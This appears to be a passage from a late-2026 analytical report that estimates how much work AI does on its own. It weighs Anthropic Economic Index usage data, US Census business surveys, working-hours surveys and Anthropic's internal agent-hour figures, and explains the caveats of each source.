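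The operator could measure this dependence with a drill: staff take over part of the grid at a quiet time, and the agents stand by in case the staff fail. US aviation regulators already encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low, so that they keep the skill. A drill would show how long people take to restore normal service, which a count of automated decisions can't show. If the operator thought even a small drill was too dangerous, it would already depend heavily on its agents.

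## How much AI does on its own, according to usage records

Any test of the four views has to start with how much work AI already does without people. AI companies have the most direct evidence, because every request to their models passes through their systems. Since February 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures from its usage records in reports called the Anthropic Economic Index.

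### How Anthropic counts

For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million random conversations from Claude.ai, its service for the general public. It also sampled one million records from its application programming interface (API), which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025.

Claude then matched each conversation in the samples to an O*NET task. The most common task was correcting errors in software. Claude also judged whether the conversation was for work, how long a person would have needed without AI, and whether the task succeeded. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only aggregate results. They compared some of Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describe the new measures as right in direction but not exact.

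Claude also sorts conversations by how the user and the AI divided the work.

| Interaction type | What happens | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
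| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

A request to translate a document is directive. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop. Distinguishing a feedback loop from task iteration takes judgement, since a user who asks for four changes to an email could be doing either.

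### The share of conversations people hand over

The table gives automation as a share of all sampled conversations or API records. The last figure for Claude.ai comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March edition.

| Period | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | About 75% |
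| February 2026 | 44% | Sharply lower |

eWeek's *Understanding AI's Impact on the Economy* reports that the first edition found 43% automation and 57% augmentation, whereas Anthropic now gives 41% and 56% as the starting point. The older figures add up to 100% and the newer ones to 97%, so the first edition probably left out conversations that fitted none of the five types.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the only time in the series. But *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the August figure depended on which model classified the data. Automation's share was 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7 on the same data. That four-point difference is as large as the fall over the next three months, and larger than the rise from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic sees a gradual upward trend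 with a temporary spike in August, but a flat line fits the figures about as well.

A flat line would be surprising, because the models improved a lot over that year. One possible reason is that people get better results by staying involved. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to succeed. Business Data Solutions puts the directive share at 29% for the longer-term users and 38% for the rest. Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would automate more. However, people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

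Another reason is that programmers have been moving their work from Claude.ai to the API, where automation is more common. Automation could therefore rise across Anthropic's products as a whole while staying flat on Claude.ai. Averaging the two columns wouldn't give the overall figure, because the samples are the same size regardless of how much traffic each product carries.

### Why automation on the API fell

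The March edition reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" since November, but the main text didn't give the size of the fall or a reason for it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, but Anthropic's main text doesn't mention such a change.

The most likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had grown to a large share of the API sample. It splits a job into many small calls to the model, but each API record contains only one prompt and one response, and Anthropic can't link it to the others. If a developer asks for a new feature and Claude Code makes 50 calls to build it, the classifier may receive 50 fragments, few of which look like someone handing over a task.

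Augmentation on the API rose only slightly in the same edition, so most of the fall in automation must be matched by a rise in records that fit none of the five types. We would also expect such a rise if the sample had filled up with fragments, but not if businesses had started working more closely with Claude.

The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses took work back from AI. Over the same three months, automated sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API traffic. So did automated work that monitors markets and proposes investments.

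### How much people leave to AI's judgement

People can hand a task to AI without leaving much to its judgement. Anthropic notes that a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, but Claude has little to decide. Anthropic therefore has Claude rate its own autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), based on how much decision-making the user left to it.

More automated use does not always give AI more autonomy. In the November 2025 data, API records were much more likely to be automated than Claude.ai records, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. This may be partly because businesses often use the API for routine work such as sorting emails and processing invoices. Claude estimated that a person would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task.

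In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. Across all conversations, average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when making the same kind of request, and the rest because they made different kinds of requests.

A gap of 0.37 points is less than a tenth of the scale's length, and its practical meaning is hard to judge. The difference is clearer for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

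More capable models don't seem to explain the whole gap. Opus, Anthropic's most powerful class of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People who choose Claude Code may already be keener to delegate. Still, the result suggests that a firm could hand over many more decisions by moving its staff from a chatbot to an agent, without changing the underlying model.

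As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had last updated the Index on 26 June, so the series does not cover the second half of the year.

### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures delegation by counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed them to the user or to Claude.

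On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had around four prompts, and Claude took about ten actions after each one.

People who knew more about the subject got Claude to do more at a time. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Experts were also at least partly successful more often, and much less likely to give up when something went wrong. In these sessions, heavy delegation often went with a good understanding of the work. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that people delegate because they can no longer follow what AI is doing.

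The 70% figure may be too high for Claude Code as a whole. The study includes only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. The study also counts all decisions equally, so a choice of product has the same weight as a choice of how to organise its menu.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

Researchers relate usage to jobs by comparing what AI could do in each occupation with what people already use it for. Anthropic takes its measure of what AI could do, called theoretical exposure, from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

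Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, counts a task if AI could theoretically speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Anthropic then averages across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the time it takes.

Suppose bookkeepers spend 50% of their time entering invoices, 30% preparing reports and 20% meeting clients. If people use Claude to fully automate the first task, work with it on the second and don't use it for the third, bookkeepers' observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

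Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% for the broad group of computer and mathematical occupations, which includes programmers, and at 90% for the office and administrative group, which includes data entry. Observed exposure is zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

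Observed exposure is usually far below theoretical exposure. In the computer and mathematical group as a whole, observed exposure is 33%. In sales, it is 27%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 62% (Euronews, 2026). In architecture and engineering, it is roughly 4%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 85%.

Weak models are only one possible reason for the gap. Laws and the need for particular software or human checks can also slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. If obstacles like these explain most of the gap, a change in the law or new software could close it quickly, without any improvement in AI.

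A task counts toward observed exposure once enough people use Claude for it, even if most people who do that task for a living never use AI. The measure therefore shows where automation has started but not how far it has gone, so the 67% doesn't mean that Claude does two-thirds of all data entry. It also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models. The theoretical scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they are probably too low by now.

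In the January edition of the Index, weighting tasks by how much time they take and how often Claude succeeds at them changes some occupations' scores considerably. Claude covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks (22%), but one of those, reading documents and entering the data, takes up more of their time than any other task. With the weighting, data entry had one of the highest scores of any occupation. Radiologists also scored higher than on a simple count of tasks, because Claude succeeded at interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists scored lower, because Claude couldn't do their laboratory work.

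### Which tasks people keep

Workers in two occupations with the same exposure to AI could end up with very different leverage, depending on which tasks AI takes. Anthropic estimated how many years of education each task requires, then removed the tasks that appeared in its usage records. The removed tasks required an average of 14.4 years, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy, so the remaining work was slightly less skilled.

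If AI took over planning itineraries for travel agents and bookkeeping for property managers, the agents would be left with tasks such as printing tickets and taking payments, while the managers would still negotiate contracts and deal with owners. An employer could probably replace a striking ticket clerk more easily than a negotiator who knows the building and its tenants, so the travel agents would have less leverage even if AI had taken the same share of both jobs.

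Education is an imperfect guide to this. Connecting wires to circuit breakers, a task electricians do, is rated as needing little schooling, but few people would want an untrained replacement to do it.

### What users say about their own jobs

In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do on its own. This is close to a measure of autonomous performance, but it covers what AI could do rather than what it does. The answers from about 9,700 people were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

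The survey respondents were far from typical of US workers. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and the survey excluded people who seldom used Claude. Respondents may also overrate AI's ability to do tasks they have never tried to give it.

Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. They often said AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context their work needed, or couldn't build trust and manage people. The gap fits Drago and Laine's prediction that junior staff will lose their leverage first, but it is evidence of what people believe, not of what employers have done.

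People who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and the most likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. They could be right for now. A worker who gets twice as much done with an AI system may well be worth more to her employer, until the employer finds that the system can do the work without her.

### From one company's traffic to the economy

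The main problem with using the automation share to set a threshold is that its denominator includes only conversations with Claude. Suppose an office does 1,000 tasks a month. In spring it uses Claude for 100 of them and hands over 45 completely. By autumn it uses Claude for 400 and hands over 120 completely. The automation share has fallen from 45% to 30%, even though the share of the office's tasks handed over completely has risen from 4.5% to 12%.

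| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with Claude | 100 | 400 |
| Tasks handed over completely | 45 | 120 |
| Automation share of Claude use | 45% | 30% |
| Share of all the office's work handed over | 4.5% | 12% |

The automation share has fallen by a third, while the share of the office's work that AI does on its own has nearly tripled. The Index reports only automation shares, and an economy-wide estimate would have to include businesses that don't use Claude. The API sample also leaves out some businesses that do, because, according to Anthropic, it excludes traffic that reaches Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

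Other companies' records have the same limitation and use different categories. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or code, and the other 11% did neither. Requests to produce something made up 56% of work-related messages. That is higher than any automation figure for Claude.ai, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI classified single messages. A request for the tenth revision of a paragraph would count as asking ChatGPT to produce something, whereas Anthropic might class the whole conversation as task iteration. In both studies, a good deal of chatbot use consists of asking for explanations, which leaves people to do the work themselves.

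The automation share also includes conversations in which people stay quite involved. On Claude.ai in November 2025, automation made up 45% of conversations, of which 32 points were directive conversations and 13 were feedback loops. On the API, 64% of records were directive. The directive share is closer to a measure of what AI does on its own, but it is still too high because it includes failed attempts. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records to be successful. Anthropic also can't see how much people correct the work afterwards.

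Much of this use isn't economic. In February 2026, work accounted for 45% of Claude.ai conversations, personal use for 42% and coursework for 12%. The automation share counts conversations equally whatever their economic value, so a request for a haiku counts as much as a request for a company's accounts.

Conversations also differ widely in value. In the work-related chat and Cowork conversations that Anthropic studied in June, building an app typically took more than three times as much computing as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as much. Tasks from better-paid occupations used more computing on average, and people stayed more involved in them, with about one and a half times as many turns as in tasks from the lowest-paid third. If people generally stay more involved in more valuable work, AI's share of the value would be lower than its share of the conversations,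 much as AI handled 90% of the lender's applications but only 8% of the money.

Anthropic has tried to estimate the economic value of Claude's usage from the time Claude saves on each task and what people earn for doing it. It estimated that, with widespread adoption, the usage it saw in November 2025 would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. Allowing for failed tasks reduced this to 1.2 points using the Claude.ai data and 1.0 using the API data. Anthropic then assumed that the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier example of bottlenecks. That reduced the estimates to 0.8 and 0.6 points. Accounting for Claude's failures and for the remaining human tasks that limit the gains from the others therefore cut the original estimate by more than half, with no change in the underlying conversations.

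Anthropic has also counted hours for its own workforce. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But one person can run several agents at once, and an agent may spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes or in a week, so the ratio doesn't mean that AI does six-sevenths of the company's work.

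## How much work businesses have handed to AI, according to surveys

A figure for the whole economy has to come from surveys. The largest in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). A different panel gets the questions every two weeks, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers employers of all sizes outside farming, but it leaves out governments and self-employed people with no staff.

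### A change of wording and the latest rate

Until November 2025, the survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. That brought the share to a little under 10%.

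The Census Bureau's question about AI use was poorly worded. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned in an interview that they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software to companies, and its economist had complained about the wording for nearly a year.

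On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking instead about AI "in any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first result was 17.3%. A government shutdown had stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*), leaving a gap in the data just before the change. But adoption had been growing by only about a third of a point a month, so growth during the gap would account for less than one point of the jump, and nearly all of the jump must have come from the new wording.

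The rate has risen steadily since then. It was 25.0% for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the bureau's figures. By then the bureau had changed the question again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The rate was 24.6% before the change and 24.2% just after, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

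Large firms use AI more than small ones. Across the six surveys up to 4 October, the average rate of AI use was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, by Willison's calculation, and between 21% and 24% for each size group below 50 employees.

### What firms do with it

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added a longer set of questions about AI. Around 117,000 businesses replied, about 10% of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms were using AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of all employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

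About 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual rate reached 21.7% at the end of June, so businesses predicted their own adoption well, at least over a short period.

The supplement also covered AI's effect on employees' tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks. Among the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

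The 66% must be a share of the firms that reported some effect from AI, not of all firms using it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 51.5% of AI-using firms nationally chose "none of the above" when asked what AI had done, so at most 48.5% can have used it to augment tasks.

In the same breakdown, only 10.1% of AI-using firms said AI had replaced a task that an employee used to do, while 16.1% said it had replaced existing software or equipment. Many of the firms that replaced software or equipment with AI therefore did so without replacing an employee's task.

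Job cuts were rarer still. The bureau asked only firms that used AI whether it had reduced their employment, and about 2% said it had, which is less than half a per cent of all firms. Cuts were more common among firms that had put AI into many functions or had reorganised around it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Once the analysis controlled for both, employees' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link to cuts. This may be because a worker with a chatbot is mostly making her own job easier, whereas a firm that redesigns a department around AI is deciding how many people it needs.

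Survey questions about job cuts can miss much of AI's effect on employment, though, because a firm that leaves a vacancy unfilled can truthfully report that AI has cut no jobs. In an October survey of small businesses, firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026).

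### Why other surveys give higher rates

The Census figures may seem low next to reports that most businesses already use AI. Allen compares them with two other surveys from late 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they use generative AI for their jobs. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is based on executives' answers about their firms, companies that used AI accounted for 78% of employment.

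The Atlanta survey is also the American part of a larger study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The study put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs got a higher figure, 86%, from US small businesses in August 2026 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

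| Survey | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% of firms, with 32% of employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey | A worker uses generative AI for the job | Nov 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | The firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | Nov 2025 | Firms with 78% of employment |
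| Four-country executive survey | The same seven kinds | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 69% of firms |
| Goldman Sachs | The business uses AI | Aug 2026 | 86% of small businesses surveyed |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because of whom each one counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment, and they are the most likely to use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally will therefore give a lower rate of AI use than one that weights firms by number of employees.

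Weighting by employment raises the Census survey's rate to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the Atlanta survey. Even among the largest firms in the Census survey, fewer than half say they use AI.

Most of the gap must therefore come from the other causes Allen lists. The Atlanta survey names seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, and an executive who ticks any of them counts as a user. A long list probably helps executives remember uses they would otherwise forget. Executives may also say they use AI because they feel they ought to. In the Census survey, about a tenth of respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, and others may assume the question is only about serious use.

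The Census figures are probably too low. According to the supplement, firms where any employee had used AI for work in the previous six months accounted for 41% of employment. But in a survey of workers, 41% say they use it themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. The Census survey leaves out government staff, but that can hardly explain the mismatch. More likely, the person who fills in the form for a firm often doesn't know whether colleagues use AI.

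The Goldman Sachs figure, by contrast, overstates AI use among small businesses. All 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses, and owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools. The Census rate for firms with fewer than five employees was about 23% in the autumn. The more informative Goldman Sachs result is that only 15% of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among owners who used AI, 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

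Estimates of how many firms use AI vary from survey to survey, but the surveys fairly consistently find that it has replaced little work. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. American employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5%.

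### How much working time involves AI

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as to someone who works with AI all day. The Real-Time Population Survey avoids this by recording how many days people say they used generative AI in the last week, and for how long. In August 2026 people spent 5.3% of all working hours using it, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. That is an average of about two hours in a 40-hour week, including the majority who didn't use it at all.

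The figure had been 6.3% in the second quarter, up from 4.1% in 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The drop since then may well be noise. Each round of the survey has only about 5,000 respondents, and they give their hours in ranges, as Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) notes. People are also unlikely to have cut their use by a sixth in a few months while the share of businesses using AI kept rising.

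Other evidence suggests that people spend only modest amounts of time using AI at work. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring employees' computers, examined 443 million hours of work at 1,111 organisations. Exame reports that 57% of the AI users in those records spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools. Computer logs probably understate AI's role, because they don't count the time a worker spends editing an AI's answer in another program, but workers may also overstate it.

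In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the same economists (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) showed each worker the ten most important activities for their occupation, taken from O*NET, and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". Equitable Growth (2026), the research centre that published the paper, has a summary covering nearly 14,000 workers. In fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the people doing the task used AI for it. The highest rate was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and nobody reported using AI to drive a truck.

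This matters for any measure that treats a task as something AI either does or doesn't do. Suppose 60% of analysts use AI to prepare research reports. If AI users went on strike, or the AI failed, the other 40% would still know how to write a report without it. That useful reserve of skill would disappear if they took up AI too. Bick and colleagues expect adoption to deepen, because people who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

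### A first estimate from the firms

No survey measures the share of the economy's work that firms have handed over to AI, but the Census results give a rough ceiling. Firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment. At most 34% of those firms used AI for more than augmentation, and at most 29% of the firms that replaced tasks replaced more than a small number. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.2%, so around the start of 2026, at most about 3% of employment was in firms that had replaced more than a small number of tasks with AI.

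That estimate is the share of people who work at such firms. The share of work that AI does must be much smaller, because if a company with 1,000 employees replaces 50 of its tasks, the estimate counts all 1,000 employees.

The 34% is also too high, because it comes only from firms that reported some effect and includes firms where AI only created new tasks. Using the 10.1% of AI-using firms that had replaced an employee's task lowers the estimate to 0.9%.

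The calculation's weak point is that the 32% is weighted by employment, while the other percentages count every firm equally. If large firms are more likely than small ones to replace tasks, the true figure is higher. For example, doubling both the 10.1% and the 29% would give 3.7%. The 32% may also be too low, so the table repeats the calculation with the Atlanta survey's 78%.

| Employment in firms using AI | If 34% of them replaced tasks | If 10.1% of them replaced tasks |
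|---|---|---|
| 32% (Census Bureau) | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 78% (Atlanta survey) | 7.7% | 2.3% |

The bottom row is probably too high, since firms that count as users in only one of the surveys are likely to be light users. All four figures are nearly a year old. The share of firms using AI has risen by two-fifths since the supplement, from 17.9% to 25.0%. If employment in those firms has grown in proportion and nothing else has changed, the 3.2% figure would now be 4.4% and the 0.9% figure would be 1.3%.

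### A second estimate from the hours

We can also estimate the share of work handed to AI from working time. People spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and 44% of Claude.ai conversations in the latest data were for automation. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 2.3% of working hours spent using AI for automation.

This leaves out the time AI saves. Workers reported that it saved them 2.1% of total hours, so for every 100 hours they worked, the same output would have taken about 102.1 hours without AI. The part AI helped with would have taken 7.4 of those hours, or 7.2%, and 44% of that is 3.2%. Counting the hours the work would have taken without AI is the better way to measure how much work AI does, as it was for the lender's staff hours.

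The automated share is the least certain part of the estimate. It is a share of conversations, and handing over a task may take a minute while working on one with AI takes an hour. Automation therefore probably accounts for less than 44% of the time. Using the roughly 75% that Anthropic found for API traffic in November 2025 would raise the estimate to 5.4%.

The two sources are also hard to combine because their results differ on what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that no two of the four sources were correlated above 0.4. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that O*NET lists as doing this. A lawyer editing a brief is drafting a legal document, but software can't identify her as a lawyer from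 the text alone. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of occupational exposure based on chat records, such as Anthropic's, are likely to be inaccurate. The automated share depends less on knowing someone's occupation, so it may be more reliable than the task labels.

The time saved provides a check that doesn't use chat records. If AI has removed about 2% of the hours people would otherwise have worked, and people can judge their own savings, then it does at least roughly 2% of their former work. The checks are crude, but none of them suggests that generative AI was doing as much as a tenth of American work on its own by the summer of 2026.

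### How far that is from a threshold

The 3% figure covers only AI, while the bottleneck models, in which workers' income often collapses at automation levels above 80%, count every kind of machine. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines had already automated 81% of tasks by 2023. If AI has since taken over 3% of the work that people still did, it has automated 3% of the remaining 19%, which raises the total by about 0.6 points.

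In the simple formula that reproduces the 2023 figures, a step of 0.6 points lowers the labour share by about three points if the economy adds no machines. A rise of less than 6% in machine work per unit of human work would cancel the fall. Firms have added so much computing capacity since 2023 that they may well have achieved that rise. Even so, a small share of human work can noticeably affect who gets the income when machines already do most of the rest.

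### What both estimates leave out

The hours survey's most serious omission is the work of AI agents that run unattended. The survey measures people's time, so an employee who starts an agent in the evening and reads its results the next morning might report ten minutes of AI use for what would once have been a week's work. She might count the rest of that week in her estimate of time saved, but only if she would otherwise have done the work herself. As agents improve, the hours people spend using AI could fall while AI does more work.

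The Census questions have a different limitation. They ask about tasks "previously done by employees" and cover only the last six months. A start-up that has used agents for its bookkeeping since it opened may reasonably answer no, because no employee did that work before. So may a firm that automated its customer service two years ago.

Work can also move from a firm to its customers. PYMNTS reports that small businesses that often use AI estimate they lost 7% of their revenue because customers used AI instead of paying them. If a shop owner asks a chatbot to write an advertisement she would once have bought from an agency, the agency loses the work without automating anything.

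The surveys also mostly miss older software. The hours survey covers only generative AI, so it excludes trading algorithms and the statistical models that approve loans. The Census question includes machine learning, but a bank that has used computers to score borrowers for decades is unlikely to report that AI replaced a task in the last six months. This omission matters because being refused a loan by a program affects the applicant in much the same way whether or not the program is a language model.

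Neither estimate measures how hard it would be to take the work back, which matters most on the dependence view. A US Chamber of Commerce survey comes a little closer. It found that 78% of small businesses using AI said limits on access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). However, the Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in that answer, and slower growth is much less serious than being unable to operate.

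Firms use AI unevenly, which a national average doesn't show. According to econlab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, a newsletter by Ramp's economist, 55.9% of the businesses that use Ramp's cards and software paid for AI in September 2026, but 1% of them accounted for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. That top 1% spent $9,568 per employee on AI that month. At that rate, a firm would spend about $115,000 per employee a year, more than most American workers earn. AI could therefore do 3% of the work in an economy but most of the work at some firms.

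## Whether people still decide when AI does most of the work

Anthropic is probably the best-documented firm of this kind, because it has rebuilt much of its work around its models and published the results. Wilmers and colleagues drew on its employment and usage records, calendars, surveys, hiring decisions and interviews with 17 employees. Across the whole company, they found six agent hours for each employee hour in August 2026, so agents accounted for 86% of combined hours. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, or 95% of combined hours, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

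### What counts as an agent hour

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how Anthropic counted hours of work. The company assumed a 40-hour week for people. For agents, it added up the running time of each agent and its subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. If an agent and its ten subagents each run for an hour, that counts as 11 hours.

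This makes very high ratios of agent hours to human hours possible. Nineteen agent hours for each human hour comes to 760 agent hours per employee over a 40-hour work week. A full week has 168 hours, so the average person in research had between four and five agents running day and night.

The estimate of human hours is rough too. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the company-wide ratio would be four to one and the agents' share 80%. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic included those agents when it reported that agent hours had passed human hours in March, so the March and August figures aren't directly comparable.

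Output is a better guide than hours to how much work the agents do. If agents did 86% of the work and people did as much as before, each employee would produce about seven times as much as without AI. Financial Express reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, commits (saved changes to code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their earlier level. Contracts per legal employee rose to 3.1 times, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times, and both hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts employee to 1.4 times.

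These figures understate AI's total contribution, because staff were already using agents in December. But they suggest that agent time turns into finished work at very different rates. A deal or a hire also needs someone outside the company to agree. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic still has people conduct its sales calls and job interviews.

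Even the fivefold rise in commits may not mean a large increase in useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, an independent study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang summarised in Diario TI, covers more than 500,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimates how much successive generations of AI coding tools increased three kinds of output. The last column gives each increase as the share of output that wouldn't exist without the tools.

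| Output | Increase with AI tools | Share that depends on the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 240% | 71% |
| Projects | 80% | 44% |
| Published releases | 30% | 23% |

One could claim that AI does most of these developers' programming by counting commits, but counting releases, which are what users receive, would put its contribution at less than a quarter. The study compared matched groups and didn't assign the tools at random, so some of the gain may come from the kind of developer who adopts AI early.

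### Signs that people remain necessary

In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A waiting agent costs very little, and an employee who keeps five sessions open and works on one at a time leaves each idle 80% of the time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting shows that agents stop for people, but not how much worse the results would be if they carried on without an answer.

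Some of the agents' requests for help are trivial. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, thinks this happens because the agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing or how busy she is. If agents learned to ask only when it mattered, the waiting time could fall sharply without people becoming any less important.

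Hiring is better evidence, because it costs money. Managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out well-defined tasks. Any employer would claim to want good judgement, and Hochstein suspects that the company still tries to assess it through ordinary coding and design interviews. But Anthropic's workforce tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. A company with early access to some of the world's strongest AI would hardly have hired so many people if agents could make decisions as well as they do.

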